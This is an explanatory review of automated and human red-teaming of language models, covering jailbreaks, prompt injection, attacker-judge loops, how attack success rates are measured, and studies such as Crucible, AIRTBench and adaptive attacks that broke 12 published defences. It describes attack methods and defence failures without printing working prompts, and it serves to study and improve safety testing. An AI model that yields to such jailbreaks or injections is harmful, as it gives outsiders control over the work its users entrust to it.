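# AI-generated adversarial prompts in red-teaming: effects on human skill and safety practice

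## What red-teaming is and how a model writes adversarial prompts

Red-teaming is the authorised testing of a system by people or programs that try to make it fail as an adversary would. AI companies use it to learn what a hostile or stubborn user could get a system to do. The red-teamer's main tool is the adversarial prompt, an input written to make a model break its rules or its instructions. People first wrote these prompts by hand, but AI models now write many of them, in numbers no human team could match. This affects how to interpret test results and which skills the people running the tests still practise.

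### From war games to language models

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red-teaming to the 1960s, when the US military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate threats from the Soviet Union. The red team played the Soviet side and the blue team played the American side. Computer security later adopted the practice and the team names. In June 1997, for example, the US Department of Defense held an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97, which involved mock cyberattacks and had the National Security Agency as the red team.

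Security testers have since developed practices that AI testing is still adopting. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point to rules of engagement, which set out in advance what a team may attack and how, and to coordinated disclosure, which means telling a system's maker about a flaw and allowing time to fix it before publishing it. Testers the maker has not hired also look for a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue, report or ban people who test in good faith and within stated limits.

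Red-teaming spread to generative AI around 2022. That year, OpenAI began bringing in outside experts to red-team its models, starting with the image generator DALL-E 2 (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*). Researchers at Anthropic released 38,961 attacks for others to study (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*).

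AI red teams kept the name but seem to have kept only part of the method. Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams. No AI paper reported preparing the engagement, scanning the system or analysing its vulnerabilities before the attack, and no cyber paper reported an attack on an AI component. Papers may leave out planning that a team did, so the count is a rough guide to practice. AI flaws are also harder to fix. A small code change often removes a software bug, but many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known remedy. Sinha and colleagues see this as a reason to take more care over disclosure.

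### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. For example, if an AI homework tutor is trained to give hints but never full solutions, a pupil who gets a full solution by posing as the teacher has jailbroken it.

A prompt injection is an instruction placed in material a model reads, meant to override what the model's user or developer asked. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the page contains a line telling any AI model to print a certain phrase. If the assistant prints the phrase instead of the summary, the injection has worked. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless test of this kind, in which an attack counts as successful when the model outputs a fixed phrase unrelated to its task.

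In a jailbreak, the user works against the intentions of the model's designer, and the usual worry is harmful content. A prompt injection comes from an outsider working against the user, with leaked or deleted files and unauthorised emails the usual worries. Injections therefore matter most for agents, AI systems that can browse, open files and send messages on a user's behalf. They are also often easier to score than jailbreaks, because a program can check whether a phrase appeared or an email was sent, while a person or a model has to read a jailbroken answer to decide whether it contains real help.

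### How one model attacks another

Using one language model to attack another began with a team at DeepMind. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions, had a large chatbot answer them, and used a classifier to pick out the offensive answers. In the simplest version, the questioning model got only a one-line instruction. It produced half a million questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

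Perez and colleagues then trained the questioning model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and so shifts it towards whatever earned the reward. They rewarded it for drawing offensive replies from the chatbot. The most aggressive version got such replies to over 40% of its questions, but 78% of those questions contained the same word, because training had settled on one pattern that worked. The success rate had risen more than tenfold, while attack diversity, meaning how many different kinds of attack a tester produces rather than variants of one, had collapsed. A developer who fixed that single weakness might have removed most of the failures and learned little about the rest of the chatbot.

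In the same study, Perez and colleagues compared the models' questions with adversarial questions that paid people had written for an earlier dataset. Of the human-written questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for the models trained by reinforcement learning and 2.3% for the simplest version. They inferred that people and models try different kinds of questions, and called the two kinds of testing complementary.

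Their system improved by training on many scores. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a loop that revises individual prompts. An attacker model starts from a stated goal and writes an adversarial prompt. The target model, which is the model under test (some papers call it the defender), answers. A judge model then scores the answer to decide whether the attack succeeded. If it failed, the prompt, answer and score go back to the attacker model, which assesses its last attempt and writes a new prompt. The attacker model keeps the whole history of the exchange, while the target model receives only the current prompt.

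Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these exchanges in parallel for each goal, with at most three rounds in each, so no goal took more than 90 queries. They tried 100 goals and succeeded on 48% against GPT-4, 73% against Gemini Pro and none against Claude 2.1. Those models are long out of date, but the loop is still in use. Nasr and colleagues see much the same cycle behind most adaptive attacks, meaning attacks revised in response to the defence they face. A static test instead uses a fixed list of prompts that worked on some earlier model, and it is much easier to pass because a developer can train against the list.

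Automated attacks fall into a few families, which differ mainly in what changes between attempts. A prompted attacker model, like that of Chao and colleagues, is an ordinary language model given instructions. Its weights don't change, so it improves only within a conversation. Search methods vary a pool of candidate prompts and keep the best-scoring ones. Nasr and colleagues used a genetic algorithm of this kind, with a language model suggesting the variations. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model's weights, so what it learns on one goal carries over to others. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker model named GPT-Red through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which the target models train at the same time and become more resistant to attack as the attacker improves.

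Gradient methods use the target model's parameters to calculate which changes to the text would make the desired answer more likely, so they need a copy of the model. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish. These methods have also required many queries. The gradient method that Chao and colleagues used for comparison took about 256,000 queries per goal, while their own loop needed a few dozen on most of the models it could break. Nasr and colleagues still considered gradient attacks unreliable in 2025 and recommended methods that work on the text directly.

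### Success per attempt and success per goal

The standard measure of all these methods is the attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or goals on which an attack works. The two versions give very different numbers. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at each of ten goals, succeeding exactly once on eight of them and never on the other two. The success rate is 0.8% per attempt (8 in 1,000) and 80% per goal.

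Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates usually count the goals achieved rather than the attempts that succeed, and studies differ widely in how many attempts they allow per goal. One study they examined reported success rates of 89% for its new method and 31% for an established one on the same model, but the new method had drawn 392 answers per goal and kept the most promising, while the established one had drawn a single answer. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a different study, with no jailbreak applied, and sampled 50 answers to each from a small Llama 2 model at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the study that supplied the requests had scored 88%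 on the same model, under a somewhat different judge.

The arithmetic is short. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a goal works, and suppose that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one works is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99.3% after 500. A program can easily make 500 attempts, so a target model that resists 99% of them may still be easy to break. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, about 3.8% of OpenAI's stronger prompt injections still succeeded in July 2026, after six-fold gains on direct injections within four months. If 3.8% were the chance on every attempt at one goal, an attacker making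 100 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula assumes that p is the same for every goal, but 3.8% is an average over many attacks, and p varies from goal to goal. If half of a tester's goals had a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half had none, the average would be 1%. The formula would then give a 99.3% chance of at least one success in 500 attempts, but the tester could succeed on at most 50% of the goals.

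Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a milder version of this in real data. They reanalysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. Individual requests behaved as the formula predicts, but the average success rate over all requests rose far more slowly because a small number of them had a tiny p. The average roughly followed a power law, a curve on which every doubling of the attempts shrinks the remaining gap by the same factor. On one model, Llama 3 8B, every request was jailbroken within the allowed number of attempts, and the average rose faster than any power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the clean power law and derives a different curve by assuming a different spread of difficulty across requests. The choice of curve matters when using the results of a hundred attempts to forecast the results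 of ten thousand.

Real attempts are not independent either, and sometimes they are near copies. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a test in which all hundred attempts at a goal used the same wording, on a target model with its randomness turned off. The answers could differ only through small irregularities in the computing, so the hundred attempts revealed little more than one would have. As a remedy, the paper proposes dividing the number of distinct answers by the number of attempts. An attacker model that repeats a single pattern, like the one Perez and colleagues trained, creates a similar problem, since all its variants may fail together once the developer has fixed that weakness.

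Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. In Chao and colleagues' loop, the third prompt builds on two failures, so it ought to be more likely to succeed than the first. The formula therefore gives too high a figure when prompts are near copies, and too low a figure when the attacker learns from failures. It is much more useful for checking the claim that a small failure rate means a safe system than for making predictions.

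All of these rates depend on the judge, and judges make mistakes. Chao and colleagues tested six automatic judges on 100 prompts and answers that three experts had labelled. The judges agreed with the experts' majority 66% to 88% of the time. The judge they chose for their experiments wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless answers, which they considered the more important error to avoid, but it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. Their published success rates are therefore more likely too low than too high. In a loop, such errors also change the attack. If the judge misses a success, the attacker model keeps revising a prompt that already worked, and if the judge wrongly reports a success, the attacker model stops early.

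A judge's errors do not cancel out when target models are compared. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which half of the attacks succeed against each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If most of its errors are false alarms on one model and missed successes on the other, the measured success rates can be 60% and 46%, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the second model is safer.

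### What the human red-teamer has to be able to do

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish manual red-teaming, automated red-teaming, and mixtures of the two, such as when people write a first set of prompts and a model generates more from them. How much human skill each approach uses depends on which part of the work it hands to the model. A red-teamer needs five separate abilities: choosing what to test, writing the attack, reading the answer, judging harm, and reporting.

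Choosing what to test means deciding who might want to do what with a system, and whom it would hurt. It also means noticing problems that nobody had listed. When outside testers tested the speech functions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, they found that the model would sometimes imitate the user's voice, unprompted, when it answered. An automated loop that works through stated goals finds such behavior only if someone has included it in those goals.

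An attacker model most directly replaces the work of writing attacks. Red-teamers also have to read the target model's answers, a task that is easy to overlook. They must work out whether the target refused, helped in part or produced confident nonsense that only looks like help, and what that suggests for the next attempt. A person who writes attacks by hand reads answers all day, while someone who receives a success rate at the end of an automated run may read very few.

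After reading an answer, a reviewer still has to judge whether it is harmful, because an answer can comply fully with a request and do no damage. Of the 160 requests mentioned above, Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten that the original study had classed as political activity forbidden by OpenAI's policy. They judged that one answer would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Ahmad and colleagues expect fewer people to be able to make such judgments as models improve, because a reviewer needs more knowledge of a field to tell whether an advanced answer is dangerous.

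A red-teaming report records the prompt, the answer, the severity rating and the reasons for that rating, so that someone else can reproduce the finding and fix the flaw. In a fully automated loop, the attacker model writes the prompts, and the attacker and judge models do most of the reading and judging. People still choose the goals and write the report, but they must report on attacks they did not devise and answers they may not have seen.

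Using a model to write attacks could affect human skill in two ways. It could cause skill loss, which is the decline of an existing ability through lack of practice, and it could affect skill formation, which is the acquisition of a new ability. A tester who wrote attacks by hand for years and now only starts an attack program and collects its output is at risk of skill loss. A graduate who joins the same team this year has no such skill to lose, but it is unclear whether the job will teach them to write an attack or to see why one failed. A good tool might help that learning as easily as hinder it.

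To show skill loss, a researcher would have to test the same experienced people, working unaided, before and after a long period of automated work. To study skill formation, the researcher would have some beginners learn with the tool and others without it, then test everyone without it. Capture-the-flag exercises, which are used in security training, are convenient for such tests because solving a challenge reveals a hidden string that proves success, so no judge is needed. However, they mostly measure how well people find attacks and measure little of how well people judge harm.

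Measuring how well people perform with the tool is not enough to settle either question. A beginner with a strong attacker model may have a higher success rate than an expert working alone, whether the beginner has learned a great deal from it or nothing. The five abilities can also change independently. Someone who has stopped writing attacks but reads two hundred answers a day may well become worse at attacking and better at judging harm.

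## The Crucible data on manual and automated attacks

Dreadnode, an AI security company, runs a free platform called Crucible, where anyone can attack AI systems in capture-the-flag challenges. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges during a 400-day period ending in March 2025. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used scripts to automate any of their attempts, and 47.6% of those they attacked entirely by hand.

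Some challenges hid a secret in the target model's instructions. Others gave the model access to a database or a command line, which users had to exploit. Most of the target models were versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral, both long out of date. Users could type into a chat window or send requests from a program, for which Dreadnode supplied sample Python code.

The median user made 18 attempts in all, while the most active made 37,698, more than a sixth of the total. One challenge, brig1, accounted for a quarter of all attempts. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but because people kept trying, they eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they took on, though 41% of users never solved any.

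### Sorting people from scripts

Crucible's logs don't record whether a user ran a script, so Mulla and colleagues had to infer it. They grouped the attempts into sessions, each a series of attempts by one user on one challenge with no gap longer than five minutes. They then used simple rules to label the clearest cases. A session counted as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within any minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer requests. They labelled 7,603 sessions with these rules and another 159 by hand.

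Next they trained a classifier on these labels, using features such as the number of requests, the regularity of their timing and the variety of internet addresses they came from. Sessions that the classifier rated as probably automated went to two judge models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, which also read the prompts. This process identified 868 of the 19,823 sessions (4.4%) as automated.

The judges often disagreed, with Claude 3.7 flagging 580 sessions as automated and GPT-4o flagging 881. According to the paper, one judge's vote was enough to label a session automated, but that rule should have produced at least 881 automated sessions, not 868. The researchers expect they mislabelled some manual sessions as automated, but give no error rate.

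A bigger problem is that the sorting identifies automation by the number of attempts. A script that finds the flag on its third request therefore counts as manual, just like a person who types two prompts and stops.

"Automated" also means only that a program sent the prompts. The program could have worked through a fixed list, made small random changes, or passed on the output of an attacker model, and the published results don't separate these cases. The paper describes one scripted session in which a program tried 614 variations on a database request before one worked. An attack would probably have counted as manual if someone had asked a chatbot for adversarial prompts and pasted them in by hand. The study therefore compares two ways of sending prompts and gives little direct evidence about prompts written by AI.

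Mulla and colleagues calculated success rates over user-challenge pairs, counting each user once for each challenge they tried. In total, 347 pairs included at least one automated session. In 160 of these, every session was automated, and users solved the challenge 76.9% of the time. The other 187 mixed automated and manual sessions and had a success rate of 63.1%. According to the abstract, 5.2% of users used automation, but 347 is 5.2% of the roughly 6,600 pairs in the data, so the figure seems to be a percentage of pairs, not users.

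### How much volume alone could explain

The paper reports an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. At the overall success rate of 1.97% per attempt, the repeated-attempts formula gives a 15% chance of at least one success in 8 attempts and a more than 99.9% chance in 472. By this estimate, the number of attempts could explain the whole gap between the two groups, even if the scripts' prompts were no better than the ones people typed.

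However, the average of 472.5 attempts per automated session does not fit the study's totals. At that average, the 868 automated sessions would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the entire dataset contains. If the manual average is right, manual sessions account for about 152,000 attempts, which leaves an average of at most about 72 for each automated session. The published average may describe only some of the automated sessions.

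Using 72 attempts instead weakens the volume explanation but doesn't rule it out. The formula then gives a 76% chance of success. The manual figure should also be based on more than eight attempts, since there were about three sessions for every user-challenge pair. Three manual sessions of eight attempts give a 38% chance. The predicted gap is therefore 38 points, still larger than the actual gap of 22.

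These figures are rough because the chance of success varied widely between challenges. On the easiest challenge, 28% of attempts worked, but on brig1 only 0.03% did, so 72 attempts there would have given about a 2% chance of success. Users also stopped once they had found the flag, so success partly determined the number of attempts, as well as depending on it.

The formula can also overstate how much repeated attempts raise the success rate. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives success rates for injections against two Claude models after one attempt and within 15. For Opus 4.8, the formula predicts that a 0.5% rate on one attempt will rise to 7.2% within 15, but the measured rate was 5.5%. For Opus 5, it predicts a rise from 0.2% to 3.0%, but the measured rate was 2.0%. The number of attempts could plausibly account for all of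 the Crucible gap, but this calculation can't show that it does.

### Who chose to automate

Users chose whether to write a script, so it is hard to attribute the 22-point gap to automation. Writing a script takes some programming skill and usually some persistence, which would help a person working by hand too. The manual group also includes everyone who typed a few prompts out of curiosity and gave up. Mulla and colleagues report nothing about users' experience, so they can't compare similar people who used different methods.

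The researchers do discuss a related problem: people also chose when to automate. They had more reason to write a script for a very hard challenge than for one they could solve by hand in five minutes. The researchers suggest that this may exaggerate the benefit of automation on the hardest challenges.

The choice of challenge doesn't seem to explain the overall gap, though. The paper gives manual and automated success rates for each challenge. Weighting the manual rates by the approximate number of users who automated on each challenge gives an average of about 48%, almost exactly the manual group's actual rate. Users who automated were therefore working on challenges of about average difficulty for manual attackers.

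Two challenges have a large influence on the gap. No manual user solved popcorn, a database challenge on which 85% of users automated, or deeptweak, on which about half did. Without those two, the gap falls to about 17 points, with success rates of roughly 71% for automated users and 54% for manual users on the same mix of challenges. Automated users had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, but this could also be because more skilled and persistent people chose to automate.

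Many of the individual comparisons are based on very few people. On 17 of the challenges, fewer than ten users automated anything. One of the most striking gaps is on a challenge called turtle, where the success rate was 75% for automated users and 8% for manual ones, but the 75% is about three out of four people.

Mulla and colleagues suggest that the best strategy may be for people to find promising attacks and then use automation to explore variations. This is plausible, but their success rates neither directly support nor refute it. Users who mixed the two methods did worse than users who only automated, but anyone who gets stuck working by hand and then writes a script joins the mixed group, so that group would contain many people who were already struggling. To isolate the effect of the method, researchers would have to assign users to methods at random and give them equal time.

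The paper's claims about speed are weaker still. It reports that manual work was 5.2 times faster than automated work, but the median solve times it gives, 1.5 minutes for manual and 11.6 minutes for automated, differ by a factor of 7.7. Elsewhere the paper gives a median of 22 minutes for users who solved a challenge. This is longer than either figure, so the three medians can't all measure the same thing.

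Selection also affects the solve times. Easy challenges are quick to solve and rarely worth automating, and the sorting rules label very short sessions as manual regardless of how they were produced. The researchers acknowledge much of this. They still conclude that automation is faster at methodical search, although in their own figures manual users were 13 minutes faster on challenges requiring systematic exploration. For the popcorn challenge, they compare an automated time of 82 minutes with a manual time of 167 minutes in the text, but their table records no manual solves.

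### AI agents on the same platform

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), published by Dreadnode researchers in June, tested 12 AI models as attackers on 70 Crucible challenges. This avoids two weaknesses of the user data, because every model faced every challenge and the attacks were known to come from AI models. The set was broader than the earlier 30 challenges and included tasks such as fooling image classifiers and analysing data.

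Each model worked as an agent that received the same description and starter code as a human user, then wrote and ran Python programs to probe the target. A run ended when the agent submitted the correct flag or reached 100 steps. Most models attempted each challenge ten times, but GPT-4.5 made only about five attempts because OpenAI withdrew it during the study.

| Attacking model | Challenges solved at least once (of 70) | Share of runs that succeeded |
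|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 34.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 34 | 36.9% |
| o3-mini | 33 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 29 | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22 | 15.1% |
| Llama 4 17B | 7 | 1.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 2 | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0.0% |

Repeated runs helped less than one would expect from the average success rates, because the challenges varied widely in difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved many challenges in every run but never solved 27 others. Of the 70 challenges, 24 were not solved by any model. Across all models, 31.7% of runs succeeded on easy challenges, 10.7% on medium ones and 1.8% on hard ones.

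The six best models averaged 49% on the main group of prompt-injection challenges. The benchmark also uses "prompt injection" for attacks typed directly by the user. The models did much worse on most other kinds of multi-step task. Some of the low scores reflect trouble with the test software. Qwen 32B made syntax errors in all but 3 of its 700 runs, often because it mangled the tags needed to run code, so its score is a poor measure of its ability to devise attacks.

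People solved several challenges that no AI agent solved, including two similar database challenges called popcorn and librarian. Dawson and colleagues report that 38% of the people who tried popcorn solved it, and 24% of those who tried librarian did. In the earlier Crucible data, every user who solved popcorn had automated at least part of the work, so on that challenge people using scripts succeeded where AI agents working alone did not. However, the human rates come from volunteers with no fixed time limit, while each agent had a set number of steps.

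The Turtle challenge showed the opposite pattern. Only 4 of the 69 people who tried it succeeded, while three models each solved it in one of their ten runs. One of the three was Llama 4 17B, which solved almost nothing else. The successful agents found different weaknesses in the same target, which suggests that testing with several models could produce more varied attacks.

Dawson and colleagues report that agents solve in minutes challenges that take people hours or days, and that agents are more than 5,000 times faster on hard challenges. An easy challenge, bear4, took people an average of 41.6 hours and the successful models between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes.

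Those human hours almost certainly include time away from the keyboard. The paper doesn't explain how it measured them, but the earlier Crucible study timed users from their first attempt to their successful one without subtracting breaks. Someone who tried a single prompt on Friday and solved the challenge on Monday would be recorded as taking about three days. The two papers report nearly identical averages for popcorn, at 77.2 and 77.3 hours. For brig1, the benchmark gives an average of 2,439.9 hours, or more than 100 days of work around the clock.

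A few users who return weeks later can also greatly raise the average time. On whatistheflag4, a challenge to extract a guarded secret, the human average was 288 hours in the earlier study and 11.5 hours in the benchmark, which covered fewer users. The medians in the Crucible study, whether 1.5 or 22 minutes, suggest that a typical successful user needed far less time than these averages.

The agents' times have the opposite bias, because they cover only successful runs. Llama 4 17B's time of 0.3 minutes on turtle comes from its one success and leaves out nine failures. Agents may well be faster than people, but how much faster is unknown without a record of people's active working time.

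Cost is a better measure of the effort agents needed because it can include failed runs. With those included, each success cost $14.29 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $0.80 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $234.24 with GPT-4.5. An expensive model could use up a testing budget quickly if most of its runs were on challenges it couldn't solve.

All 12 models are now more than a year old. Newer ones would probably score higher, but searches found no published results for them on this benchmark. Dreadnode last updated its results on June 17, 2025, according to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The company has continued to work on automated attacks, so it has an interest in showing that automation works, which is one more reason to want an independent comparison. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* covers Dreadnode's later paper on an agent that chooses and runs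 these attacks.

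## Twelve defences attacked by algorithms and by 500 people

Crucible's users chose their own challenges and methods, so their results can't show whether people or programs write better attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published a more direct comparison, in which several hundred people and one search algorithm attacked the same 29 scenarios. The people, as a group, succeeded on all 29, while the algorithm succeeded on 69% of them.

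The comparison was part of a larger study of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the teams behind them had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates robustness

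The original teams had mostly tested their defences with either a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose attack algorithm. Those that used an algorithm ran it with limited compute and didn't adapt it to the defence.

Developers can train a defence against a fixed list of attacks, so a good score may only mean that the defence recognises those attacks. A real attacker who fails with a known prompt will look at what happened and try something else.

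Nasr and colleagues use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated office and travel tasks, to show that a static score can be a poor measure of resistance to attack. The benchmark's standard injection text never worked against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, but the search algorithm succeeded on 75% of the test cases. A developer could have added a useless filter to GPT-5 Mini, run the standard test and truthfully reported an attack success rate of 0%. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the static attack succeeded 5% of the time and the search algorithm 96%.

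Knowing how a defence works also helps an attacker. The search algorithm succeeded against a defence called MELON, on a Llama 3.3 model, 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with a full description of it.

Image-classifier researchers went through the same cycle years ago, as small variations on known attacks broke one defence after another. In that field, an algorithm that needs little compute finds attacks far better than any person. Nobody has an equally dependable algorithm for language models, and Nasr and colleagues think attacking them is more like ordinary computer security, where skilled people write attacks for a specific defence with the help of tools.

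### Four kinds of defence

Three of the 12 defences change the text around a request, for instance by marking which parts the model should trust. Another three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters, separate models that read the main model's input or output and block anything suspicious. The other two rely on a secret, such as a hidden test that the model will fail if it has followed an injected instruction.

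| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changed prompts | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95–99% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71–94% |
| Secrets | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 89% for MELON |

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence with the one or two attack methods they expected to work best, chosen from gradient attacks, reinforcement learning, search and human attackers. They warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because the tests differed from one defence to another.

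The success rate of an attack also depends on the target model. For defences added to an agent, the rates in the table come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search algorithm beat that model every time when it was undefended. With GPT-5 Mini as the target, the algorithm's success rate was at most 81% against any defence, and 47% against Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

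PIGuard withstood the attacks better than the other filters, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

The study also left out a promising group of defences, which make an agent commit to a plan before it reads any outside material. These defences would have blocked injections by design in most of the chosen scenarios. Nasr and colleagues point out that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks, but the study's results don't show that every kind of defence fails.

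### The competition

More than 500 people attacked the models in an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. In each challenge, an AgentDojo agent had an ordinary task from its user, and the participant had to make it do something else as well. Participants wrote text that the software placed in material the agent would read, and they could then watch the agent's reasoning and actions. When the agent stopped, a program checked whether the attack had worked, and the participant could revise the text and try again. The models had pseudonyms, and participants didn't know that some of them had a defence.

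A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, the word fragments that models process. The shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200, and the top scorer overall won $8,000. Participants therefore had good reason to keep shortening an attack that already worked.

This makes the success rates per submission hard to interpret. Several models had a higher rate with a defence than without one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 23.8% with the PromptGuard filter. The difference probably arose because people were refining successful attacks, or because the two versions attracted people of different skill. The filter is unlikely to have made the model weaker.

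Nasr and colleagues report that participants beat every challenge, but their tables give a success rate of 0.0% for a few challenges, including GPT-5 with and without the Protect AI filter. Rounding would explain this if fewer than one submission in 2,000 succeeded. The discrepancy may also arise because the competition required the agent to finish its user's task too, while the main results count any attack that achieved the attacker's goal.

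### One algorithm against hundreds of people

The search algorithm, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite its candidate texts, attacked 29 of the same scenarios. It had one run of up to 800 queries on each and succeeded on 20 (69%). Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as a human success if any participant solved it.

That rule makes the two figures measure different things. One is the best result from up to 500 people, and the other is the result of a single run of one program. Chouldechova and colleagues liken mismatches of this kind to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another.

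An invented example shows how much the rule can matter. Suppose 100 people and an algorithm all try the same ten scenarios. Each person solves exactly one, with ten people solving each scenario, and the algorithm solves seven. The algorithm's success rate is 70%, compared with 10% for each person, but the group scores 100% because at least one person solved each scenario.

The gap between individual participants and the algorithm was much smaller than the headline result implies. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios, and the algorithm did better than two of them. The third succeeded on 75%, or about 22, which was about two more than one run of the algorithm. That margin is too small to rank the best participant above the algorithm.

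Nasr and colleagues also describe the human group as more efficient, because the best participant used as few as 50 queries. This figure seems to leave out everyone else's queries. If 200 people each submitted 50 texts for one scenario, the group would have made 10,000 queries, compared with the algorithm's 800.

Nasr and colleagues warn that an average over all participants would underrate skilled attackers. Open competitions attract beginners as well as experts, and most of the submissions may come from beginners or from people who resubmit repeatedly, possibly with a script. The researchers also warn that attempts are a poor unit of comparison, because a person writes each text slowly while a program can produce thousands. Participants put much more effort into some scenarios than others, and they say the result would be more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts on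 each scenario.

They also expect that the algorithm would do considerably better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot from run to run. The size of the gain depends on why it failed. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success in every scenario, three runs would raise the success rate to 97%, but if the algorithm could never succeed in nine of the scenarios, the rate would stay at 69%. The study doesn't include the repeated runs needed to settle this.

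Some of the differences put the people at a disadvantage. When the algorithm attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, while participants didn't know a filter was there. Participants also earned points only if the agent still finished its user's task, a requirement that didn't apply to the algorithm.

The group figure is still useful to a developer about to release a product, because thousands of people may attack it and only one needs to find a working attack and post it online. The individual scores are more relevant to whether a human red-teamer writes better attacks than a program, and in this study they were about even. Programs have since improved. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a trained attacker model succeeded on 84% of the scenarios in a later test, while people succeeded on 13%.

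### Conversations against single messages in 2024

A year before Nasr and colleagues published, people had a much clearer lead over algorithms. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. Experienced red-teamers attacked four defences built on Llama 3 models, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection.

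A red-teamer had up to 30 minutes for each request and could talk to the model for as many turns as they liked. If they got only part of an answer, a second person started from scratch. If a reviewer rejected the result, a third person tried. Six automated attacks attempted the same requests, but each could send only one message.

| Defence | People | Best single automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks |
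|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The study is best known for finding that people achieved attack success rates above 70% against defences that automated attacks broke less than 10% of the time. This describes LAT and CYGNET well, but people reached only 52% on RR, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks. CYGNET's 0% rates under automated attack come from its developers' own tests, and Li and colleagues advise against comparing them directly with the human rate.

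The DERTA results also show that counting a success by any attacker in a group raises the success rate for programs as well as for people. No single automated attack succeeded on more than 35% of the requests, but at least one of the six succeeded on 68% of them.

Much of the human advantage probably came from holding longer conversations with the models. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn, and developers at the time often used short, single-turn exchanges to train models to refuse. The red-teamers also adapted well. Most had tested at least three leading models before release, and in a survey afterwards they described how each defence forced them to drop old habits. One had relied on a tactic against CYGNET, found LAT almost immune to it and had to find another.

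The red-teamers had more trouble with subjects they didn't know. In a separate test, Li and colleagues used 43 biology questions and a model from which they had tried to remove the relevant knowledge. The red-teamers had no technical training in biosecurity and struggled to finish within 30 minutes, so the researchers dropped the time limit. People still beat the six automated attacks combined by about 26 percentage points. Li and colleagues later released 2,912 of the human prompts for research use but withheld the most sensitive ones.

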